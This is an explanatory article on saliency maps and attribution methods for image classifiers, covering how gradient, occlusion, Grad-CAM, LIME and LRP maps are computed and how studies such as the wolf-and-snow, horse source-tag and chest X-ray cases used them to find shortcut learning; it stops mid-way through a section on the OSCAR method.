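# Saliency maps, spurious correlations and confusion between similar classes

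## What a saliency map computes, and two kinds of model error

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel or region of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers compute these maps mostly for image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. People often use them for debugging, to work out why a classifier gave a wrong label. How well this works seems to depend on the kind of error. Experiments with people suggest that saliency maps can help them notice when a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind a wolf. The maps have not helped people understand why a classifier mistakes a kit fox, a small desert fox with large ears, for a red fox.

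Researchers call the procedures that compute these maps attribution methods. These methods differ a good deal in what they measure, so the meaning of a bright patch depends on the method.

### From pixels to a class score

The classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes their usual structure. Each layer slides a set of learned filters across the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero. Some layers then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the remaining responses into one number per class, called the logit.

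Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "red fox" has a logit of 5.0, "kit fox" has 4.6 and every other class has a much lower logit, the probabilities for the two foxes are about 60% and 40%. Adding 3 to both fox logits leaves these probabilities almost unchanged.

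In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked how to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class, a question later methods also took up. They used the class's logit rather than its probability, both for saliency maps and for synthesising typical images of a class. In synthesis, they wanted to avoid raising a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. Each saliency map therefore concerns only one class, so the map for "red fox" doesn't show how the same pixels affect the score for "kit fox".

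### Gradient methods

Suppose first that the logit were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. The size of each weight would then give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among the three colour values $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$:

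$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}(x_0) \right|$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, so the method takes very little compute. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to it in the input image would change the logit a lot. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether the change would raise or lower the logit.

Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered an explanation. They shifted an image along a path too short for a person to see any difference. The derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way, although the network went on labelling the image correctly. If the gradient at one point is that erratic, an average over nearby points should mean more. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times,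 computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well for their network, and averaging more than about 50 noisy copies hardly changed the map. They chose these settings by eye because there was no correct map to compare against. A cleaner map is easier to read but not necessarily a more accurate account of the network. Averaging also leaves some noise, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of it to noisy copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range.

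Gradients have another weakness, which averaging over close neighbours does not fix. A feature can matter so much that the score has already levelled off, leaving the derivative close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give no credit to the function's only input.

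Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that carries no signal, usually an all-black one. It adds up the gradients at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class, which Sundararajan and colleagues took as a value between 0 and 1. In the toy example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the function. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral well enough.

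With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues point out this side effect for any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. Sundararajan and colleagues also concede that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

### Occlusion

A cruder approach skips the calculus. Cover part of the image, run the classifier again and see what happens to the class. With $x_{\setminus r}$ for the image with region $r$ covered, the occlusion map is

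$$O_c(r) = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{\setminus r})$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped steeply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

Occlusion is easy to explain, and it measures the effect of actually changing the input. It is also slow, because the classifier must run once for every position of the square, and the result depends on the square's size. Google PAIR's online explainer *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* shows the effect of size on a cat-and-dog classifier that had learned to detect a watermark in the corner of the cat photographs. Large squares revealed the watermark's influence, but smaller ones did not, because each hid too little of the watermark to change the prediction.

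Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) got round this by hiding many regions at once. Their method, RISE, applies thousands of random masks to the image, records the class score under each, and averages the masks, weighted by those scores. A pixel is bright in the resulting map if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. A single map takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses values computed inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. (The red, green and blue values of a photograph are also channels, but of the input.) Channels in the upper layers respond to fairly specific things. Zeiler and Fergus found one that responded to dog faces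 and another that responded to birds' legs. The image patches that most strongly activated a third seemed to have nothing in common until the visualisation highlighted the grass in their backgrounds. The top convolutional layer of their network had 256 channels.

Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer and asks how much each channel matters for the class. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ the number of positions. The channel weight is the average gradient of the logit over that channel:

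$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is then the weighted sum of all the channels, with negative totals set to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If one channel at a position has value 4 and weight 0.5, and another has value 1 and weight 2, each contributes 2 and the map shows 4 there. Different channels could have produced the same 4, so the map shows where the evidence was but not which pattern supplied it.

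The map is also coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 × 14 positions. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each position covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth appearance of published maps comes from interpolation between those blocks. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their map easily locates the cat in a picture, but that it is unclear from the map why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore also multiplied the map by a finer gradient-based one, which brought out the stripes, ears and eyes.

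### Shortcuts and class confusion

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Such a rule typically exploits a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and a label that appears in the training data but is not part of the task. For example, photographs of cows mostly show them on grass, and *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a classifier that recognises a cow on grass but does poorly on a cow indoors. Ordinary test images would not expose this fault, because the cows in them stand on grass too. Since the classifier relies on the grass to identify a cow, an accurate saliency map should highlight the ground around the animal.

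Class confusion is repeated misclassification between two particular classes that look alike. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the ResNet50 classifier on a photograph of several sheep and found that it also predicted a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The classifier relied on the animal, as it should, but assigned it to the wrong class. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the map cannot confirm it.

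Location does not fully separate the two kinds of error, because some shortcuts are on the object itself. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to use gender as a stand-in for profession. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy rose to 90%. The map helped, but a face is a reasonable place to find evidence about a person, and people had to use their own knowledge to infer that the network was relying on gender. Google PAIR built a harder case, a cat-and-dog classifier that relied on fur colour. Its maps looked sensible because they highlighted the animal's face and body.

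### Three ways to judge an explanation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The best-known test of it is deletion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed together with RISE. The test blanks out pixels in order, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. On ResNet50, the area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding occlusion window. RISE may do well on this test partly because it also works by masking pixels.

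There are more serious worries about the deletion test. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the score may drop only because a photograph full of blank patches resembles nothing in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed a reverse test, insertion, which adds the most important pixels to a blurred image first and measures how fast the probability rises. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps with sharp peaks and insertion favours spread-out ones, so two tests of the same property can rank methods differently. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness at all while no ground truth exists for deep networks.

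Another approach compares the map with human annotations. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box that an annotator drew around the object. This test is easy to run once the boxes exist, but it measures whether the map agrees with human expectations. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for high-stakes decisions.

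The remaining approach is to give people the explanation and measure what they can do with it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) distinguishes such measures of ability from questionnaires about trust and satisfaction, which record how an explanation makes people feel. The central ability is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output on new inputs. Someone who has understood the model should be able to say which images it will get wrong. The Utility score, for example, compares how accurately people predict the model's output after training with explanations and after training without them.

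The three approaches can disagree. For the cow classifier, a map that highlights the grass should do well at deletion and fail the pointing game, while a map that highlights the cow would do the opposite. Whether either map helps a person predict the classifier's next answer depends on how that person interprets it. For the black sheep, a map could pass both automatic tests, since the highlighted region drives the "cow" score and lies on the animal. A viewer might still be unable to predict whether the classifier will call the next black sheep a cow.

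## Wolves, huskies and snow: the 2016 LIME study

The claim that explanations help people notice shortcuts goes back largely to one small experiment. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. They asked 27 graduate students how it worked, before and after showing them which parts of each picture had contributed to its answer. Far more students named snow afterwards.

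The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the same paper introduced and which became one of the most popular methods of its kind. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

### How LIME works

"Model-agnostic" means that LIME works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or internal channels. Like occlusion and RISE, it hides parts of the image and measures how the score changes.

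*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default version of LIME for images, which first cuts the photograph into superpixels, often about 100 patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. A stretch of snow might form one superpixel and a dog's ear another.

LIME then makes 1,000 altered copies of the photograph. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50% chance of being covered with a flat colour. LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class that the user wants explained.

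The next step is to fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the visible superpixels. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is hidden, and let $f(x_i)$ be the classifier's probability for that copy. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2$$

(The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with this many copies.) The weight $\pi_i$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original photograph. If a fraction $h$ of the superpixels is hidden, the default weight is

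$$\pi = \exp\left( -\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-h})^2}{2\nu^2} \right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

A copy with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of about 0.50, and one with three quarters hidden about 0.14. The method is called local because of this weighting, which means the linear model has to match the classifier only on images fairly close to the one being explained.

Finally, LIME highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five. The result is a saliency map made of patches instead of pixels.

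According to Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, when all copies count equally, a superpixel's coefficient is the average probability when it is visible minus the average probability when it is hidden. If the probability of "wolf" averages 0.8 with a patch of snow visible and 0.3 with it hidden, the patch has a coefficient of 0.5.

The colour used to cover the hidden patches can change LIME's explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. The default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe is the patch's own average colour, and they warn that a patch can then get a coefficient near zero even though the classifier depends on it, because covering it changes so little. Snow is already close to a uniform white, so with this default LIME could plausibly miss the shortcut in the husky experiment.

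A linear model also adds up the effects of separate superpixels, which suits some patterns better than others. Garreau and Mardaoui tested a detector that responds only when a whole shape is visible. If the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, or about an eighth when there are four. No selection of superpixels can explain some other rules, and Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

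### A deliberately bad classifier

For the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and took the values from an early layer. They then used these values to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

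The researchers then tested the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained the bad classifier on purpose, though people sometimes retell this as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a similar piece of AI folklore, quotes and corrects a 2017 article that makes this mistake. The experiment tests whether people can recognise a strong shortcut that the researchers already know about, so it doesn't show how often classifiers learn such shortcuts by themselves.

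A bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), rebuilt the classifier and the maps, but without participants. The new classifier learned from ten wolves on snow and ten huskies without it, and used raw pixel colours rather than Inception's values. For a wolf and for a husky on snow, LIME mostly highlighted white areas, as in the original. For a husky without snow, it gave every superpixel a coefficient of zero. LIME hid superpixels behind grey patches, which never add snow, so the classifier answered "husky" for every altered copy and LIME had no differences to work with. If the thesis had recorded probabilities instead of labels, the coefficients would probably not have been exactly zero. But hiding parts of a picture can only show the effect of removing snow, not whether adding it would change the answer from "husky" to "wolf".

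The highlighted patches also changed somewhat with the random seed, the number of copies and the fill colour. Knab and colleagues list this kind of instability among LIME's known problems. Van Busschbach could still recognise the bias towards snow in the different versions, but expected the variation to matter more for subtler biases.

### Before and after the explanations

The 27 students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations.

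Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier had got eight right, but had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. Next they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

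| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had thought of snow without any map, though all of them speculated about other patterns too. The two mistakes were probably a strong hint, since both fit a rule about snow rather than one about animals. Mistakes are not always this revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a text classifier's errors and still missed serious problems in its data.

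Seventeen students already distrusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, including at least five who had not named snow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) notes that the trust questions always came after participants had seen the classifier's predictions, so its mistakes may have caused much of this distrust. After the explanations, 25 of the 27 students named snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

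Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They report no significance test, but the totals are enough for a rough one. If the second round had made no difference, a student who changed an answer would have been equally likely to change it in either direction, and a shift as lopsided as the one in naming snow would occur less than 0.3% of the time. For trust, the figure is between about 2% and 9%, depending on how many students moved against the trend, which the totals don't show. The improvement in naming snow is therefore very unlikely to be chance, while the evidence on trust is weaker.

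### Was it the map?

Even if the change between the two rounds was real, something other than the maps may have caused it. Every student answered questions about the same ten photographs, first without explanations and then with them. By the second round they had spent more time studying the pictures, and being asked the same questions again may have suggested that their first answers had missed something. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticises another study for using this fixed order, because learning between the rounds can heavily bias the result.

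The experiment also had no control explanation, such as a map that highlighted patches unrelated to the classifier. Colin and colleagues consider this control critical, since adding any picture might make people engage more with the task. Even randomly chosen patches would sometimes have drawn attention to the background. A similar worry applies to trust. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of trust studies, cites a finding that people's trust differed little between real explanations and placebic ones, which look like explanations but carry no information.

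Another problem with the trust question is that the students saw only a bad classifier. Losing trust was always the right response, so a student who became suspicious of any classifier after seeing odd grey pictures would count as a success. A fairer test would include a good classifier and check whether people kept trusting it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) describes designs of this kind, in which the researchers know how trustworthy each system is but the participants do not. It also separates the trust people show by relying on a system from the trust they report in a questionnaire. Ribeiro and colleagues measured only reported trust in this experiment.

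### Would it work for other people and other shortcuts?

Even if the maps did cause the improvement, the students were unusually well prepared compared with a user who does not suspect a shortcut. They knew what a spurious correlation was, and they were asked how the algorithm told the animals apart, which prompted them to look for one.

Ribeiro and colleagues did test people without this training, but on text classifiers. They compared two that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One relied heavily on accidental features of the messages, such as the word "Posting" in the header. It scored 94.0% on the usual test messages but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages. The researchers removed many of these features before training the other, which scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers saw explanations for both classifiers side by side and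 chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Singh says in *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a talk about the work, that 89% identified the more trustworthy model.

This result makes it less likely that only specialists can use LIME. The text experiment also compared LIME with a simpler method that removed the most influential words one by one. That method's explanations helped people choose well too, although LIME's did better. But a highlighted word such as "Posting" shows exactly what the classifier used, so it is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of an image, which shows only where to look.

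This difference hardly mattered with snow, because snow is easy to name, it was separate from the animal, and a patch of it contains little else. The scoring was also lenient, because "background" counted as a correct answer. A student could give that answer after seeing only that the highlighted area was not on the animal, without knowing whether the classifier responded to snow, brightness or something else there.

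In another example from the same paper, which Ribeiro and colleagues did not test on people, the location of the highlighted region is much less informative. Inception gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard for "electric guitar", which they took as insight into the mistake. Acoustic guitars also have fretboards, so the map shows that the network used a sensible part of the instrument, but not what about that part made "electric guitar" the more likely answer.

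O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction to the method, suggests that Inception gave a picture of a tree frog some probability of being a pool table because the frog's eyes and hands resemble billiard balls, especially on a green background. That may well be right, but the resemblance is the researchers' interpretation of the highlighted patches.

To show that the maps themselves help, a later study would need separate groups for real maps, uninformative maps and no maps, with each person in only one group. This would remove the fixed order and add the missing control. Colin and colleagues later repeated the husky test in this way and had people predict the classifier's answers instead of reporting their trust. To find out how far the benefit extends, researchers would also need to test people who have not studied machine learning, and to use shortcuts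 that lie on the object or are hard to describe.

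## Source tags on horse photographs and hospital marks on X-rays

Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow shortcut deliberately, but researchers have also found shortcuts that arose by accident. In those cases, a bright patch on a saliency map only gave them reason to suspect a shortcut, and most of the evidence came from further tests.

### The horse tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small patches of an image. Both did very well on the benchmark's test photographs, including those of horses.

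To see what each classifier relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This attribution method starts from the score for a class and works backwards through the model, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer until every pixel has a share. If $R_j$ is the share of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activation, neuron $i$ receives

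$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Suppose neuron $j$ has a share of 6 and only two neurons feed it, with contributions of 2 and 1. They receive 4 and 2 respectively. Each neuron's whole share is passed on in this way, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the score. Unlike a gradient map, LRP therefore divides up the score that the image received. There is also a version of LRP for Fisher vector classifiers.

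For a photograph of a horse and rider, the neural network's map highlighted both. The Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner, where a source tag, a small piece of text, credited the photograph's origin. About one in five of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed, since people rarely look through a whole dataset of this size. As with the cows on grass, good test results did not reveal the problem.

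The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled a car, the classifier changed its label to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

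### Spectral relevance analysis

Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so a person who checked only a few maps could easily have missed the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. It computes an LRP map for every image and shrinks the maps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links each map to the maps most like it and finds groups from the eigenvalues of the resulting similarity graph. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are clearly separate. A person then looks at the few groups that SpRAy finds.

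SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs. In one group, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. SpRAy grouped the maps automatically, but people still had to work out what those in each group had in common.

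SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had handled the horses properly. The network accepted only square photographs, so the researchers had padded the others by filling in their margins. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes without spotting this. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

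The aeroplane case is arguably better evidence that saliency maps are useful, because the researchers had introduced the shortcut themselves when preparing the images and had no reason to suspect it. It also shows that a person may learn little from looking at maps one at a time.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Medical images also have a kind of source tag. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing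 yields 0.5.

The likely reason was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training site, Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the other, the NIH. A model that ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the combined test set. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each site. Its maps were especially bright in the corners, where technicians place a metal token during the scan. Many other parts of the image also indicated the correct hospital, so painting over the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

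These maps came from the network that recognised hospitals, not from the one that diagnosed pneumonia. They showed that a shortcut was available but not that the diagnostic network used it. To test this, the researchers resampled the training data. When both training sites had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from those sites. When they made the rate ten times higher at one site than at the other, results at the training sites improved, but results in Indiana did not. A network that had become better at recognising pneumonia should have improved in Indiana too.

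*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found a similar problem in COVID-19 detectors. Early datasets often took the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the disease. The paper's networks were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources, but their AUC fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

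These maps also highlighted the lungs, so they could have reassured a hopeful viewer. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. This shifted the networks' scores more than swapping randomly chosen patches typically did, a useful comparison because any clumsy edit can change the scores slightly. In both studies, the people reading the maps were researchers already worried about shortcuts, unlike a clinician who sees a map in daily work.

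### Would the tag have been bright anyway?

The horse study became a standard example of what attribution methods can do. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that the methods get too much credit for it. The map highlighted the tag, and the tag was a shortcut, but nobody had checked whether the map would also have highlighted it in a classifier that did not use it. A tag has sharp edges and stands out from its background. If maps tend to highlight conspicuous things, this map may have highlighted the tag for that reason and been right by luck.

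For their main experiment, they prepared three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue to the class. In the second, half the pictures in each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three kinds of image. The table gives the AUC.

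| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each class | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, and they did much worse once the watermark stopped being informative. If saliency maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in their maps than in the other networks' maps.

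Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP with the settings from the horse study. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, however the network was trained. Across all three training versions, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. When they compared just the networks that had learned the shortcut with those trained on data where the watermark was equally common in both classes, the difference in training accounted for only 2–3%. The methods assigned the watermark the *most* importance in networks trained without any watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced pictures rather similar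 to the attribution maps.

They also reversed the numerical coding of colours, so that high values meant dark instead of bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But for some methods, including one of the two versions of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it. Another experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, importance again followed the brightness of the test image much more than the role brightness had played in training.

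The finding about the horses still holds, because pasting the tag onto the Ferrari changed the classifier's answer, and that test didn't involve a map. It is uncertain whether the map highlighted the tag because the classifier used it. The original study contains some evidence that it did, since the neural network's map of the same photograph highlighted the horse and rider instead. But the two classifiers had very different designs and needed different versions of LRP, so this was not a controlled comparison.

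Two features of the new experiment may also make the methods look worse than they are. Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the importance values, so their measure does not distinguish a watermark that counted towards "dog" from one that counted against it. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so some of the brightness may accurately reflect a disturbance. This is still a problem for someone looking for shortcuts, because a bright watermark can mean either that the network relies on it or that the network was trained without watermarks. Every method did give the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a clue in training. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and default settings throughout, and acknowledge that other choices might give a more nuanced picture.

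### Segment Attribution Tables

One remedy is to keep the test images fixed and compare the maps of several models. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, did this by pooling maps by the name of each highlighted thing instead of its position. They point out that SpRAy would probably split a tag whose position varies into several groups, as it did with the horse photographs in portrait and landscape format.

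Their Segment Attribution Tables need a second model that outlines named parts of a picture, such as "eyes" or "mane". For a part $i$ that covers the set of pixels $M_i$, the table records the average of the saliency map $A$ over those pixels:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{(x,y) \in M_i} A_{x,y}$$

If the map has negative values, the method takes the absolute value only after averaging over each part, so positive and negative values within a part cancel. It then ranks the parts of each image and averages the ranks over many images.

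To test the tables, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with watermarks in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They varied the share of watermarked zebras between networks and made every table from the same set of watermarked test images. The watermark clearly stood out in the tables once the share reached about 15%. It was much harder to detect from accuracy, which at 25% still differed by only 3.6 percentage points between watermarked and clean test images. In the most extreme case the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every watermarked animal as a zebra and every other animal as a horse.

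The watermarks were equally conspicuous for every network here, so their appearance alone cannot explain why they rose in the ranking. Clark and colleagues, however, found that training hardly mattered, possibly because they dropped the sign of each pixel's value before averaging, which would keep noisy values that cancel in the tables. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Hinns and Martens also tried their method on photographs of six activities. The training pictures link each activity to a setting, such as climbing to rock walls. For three of the activities, they made a table for each of two networks, one of which had also trained on pictures with more varied settings. The person should matter most, but came first in only one of the six tables. The network with more varied training gave the person more weight than the other network did in all three activities.

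The main weakness of the tables is that they cover only the parts someone thought to list. For the zebras, the researchers gave the outlining model twelve names, including "watermark". Someone who did not suspect a watermark would have had no row for it, though the table might still have shown an odd reliance on the background if that was on the list.

### OSCAR

People cannot name some shortcuts because they cannot see them. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally cannot identify features that would let them do so reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shortcuts with OSCAR, a method that compares the maps of three models: the model under audit, a reference model that learned the same task from balanced data, and a model that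 predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex.

OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by their average importance to each model, and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. This gives one ranking per model. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model. Some resemblance is innocent, though, since all three models might rank the centre of the chest highly. OSCAR therefore uses regression to predict the audited model's ranking and the sex model's ranking from the reference model's, and correlates what is left over:

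$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\left(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{attribute}}\right)$$

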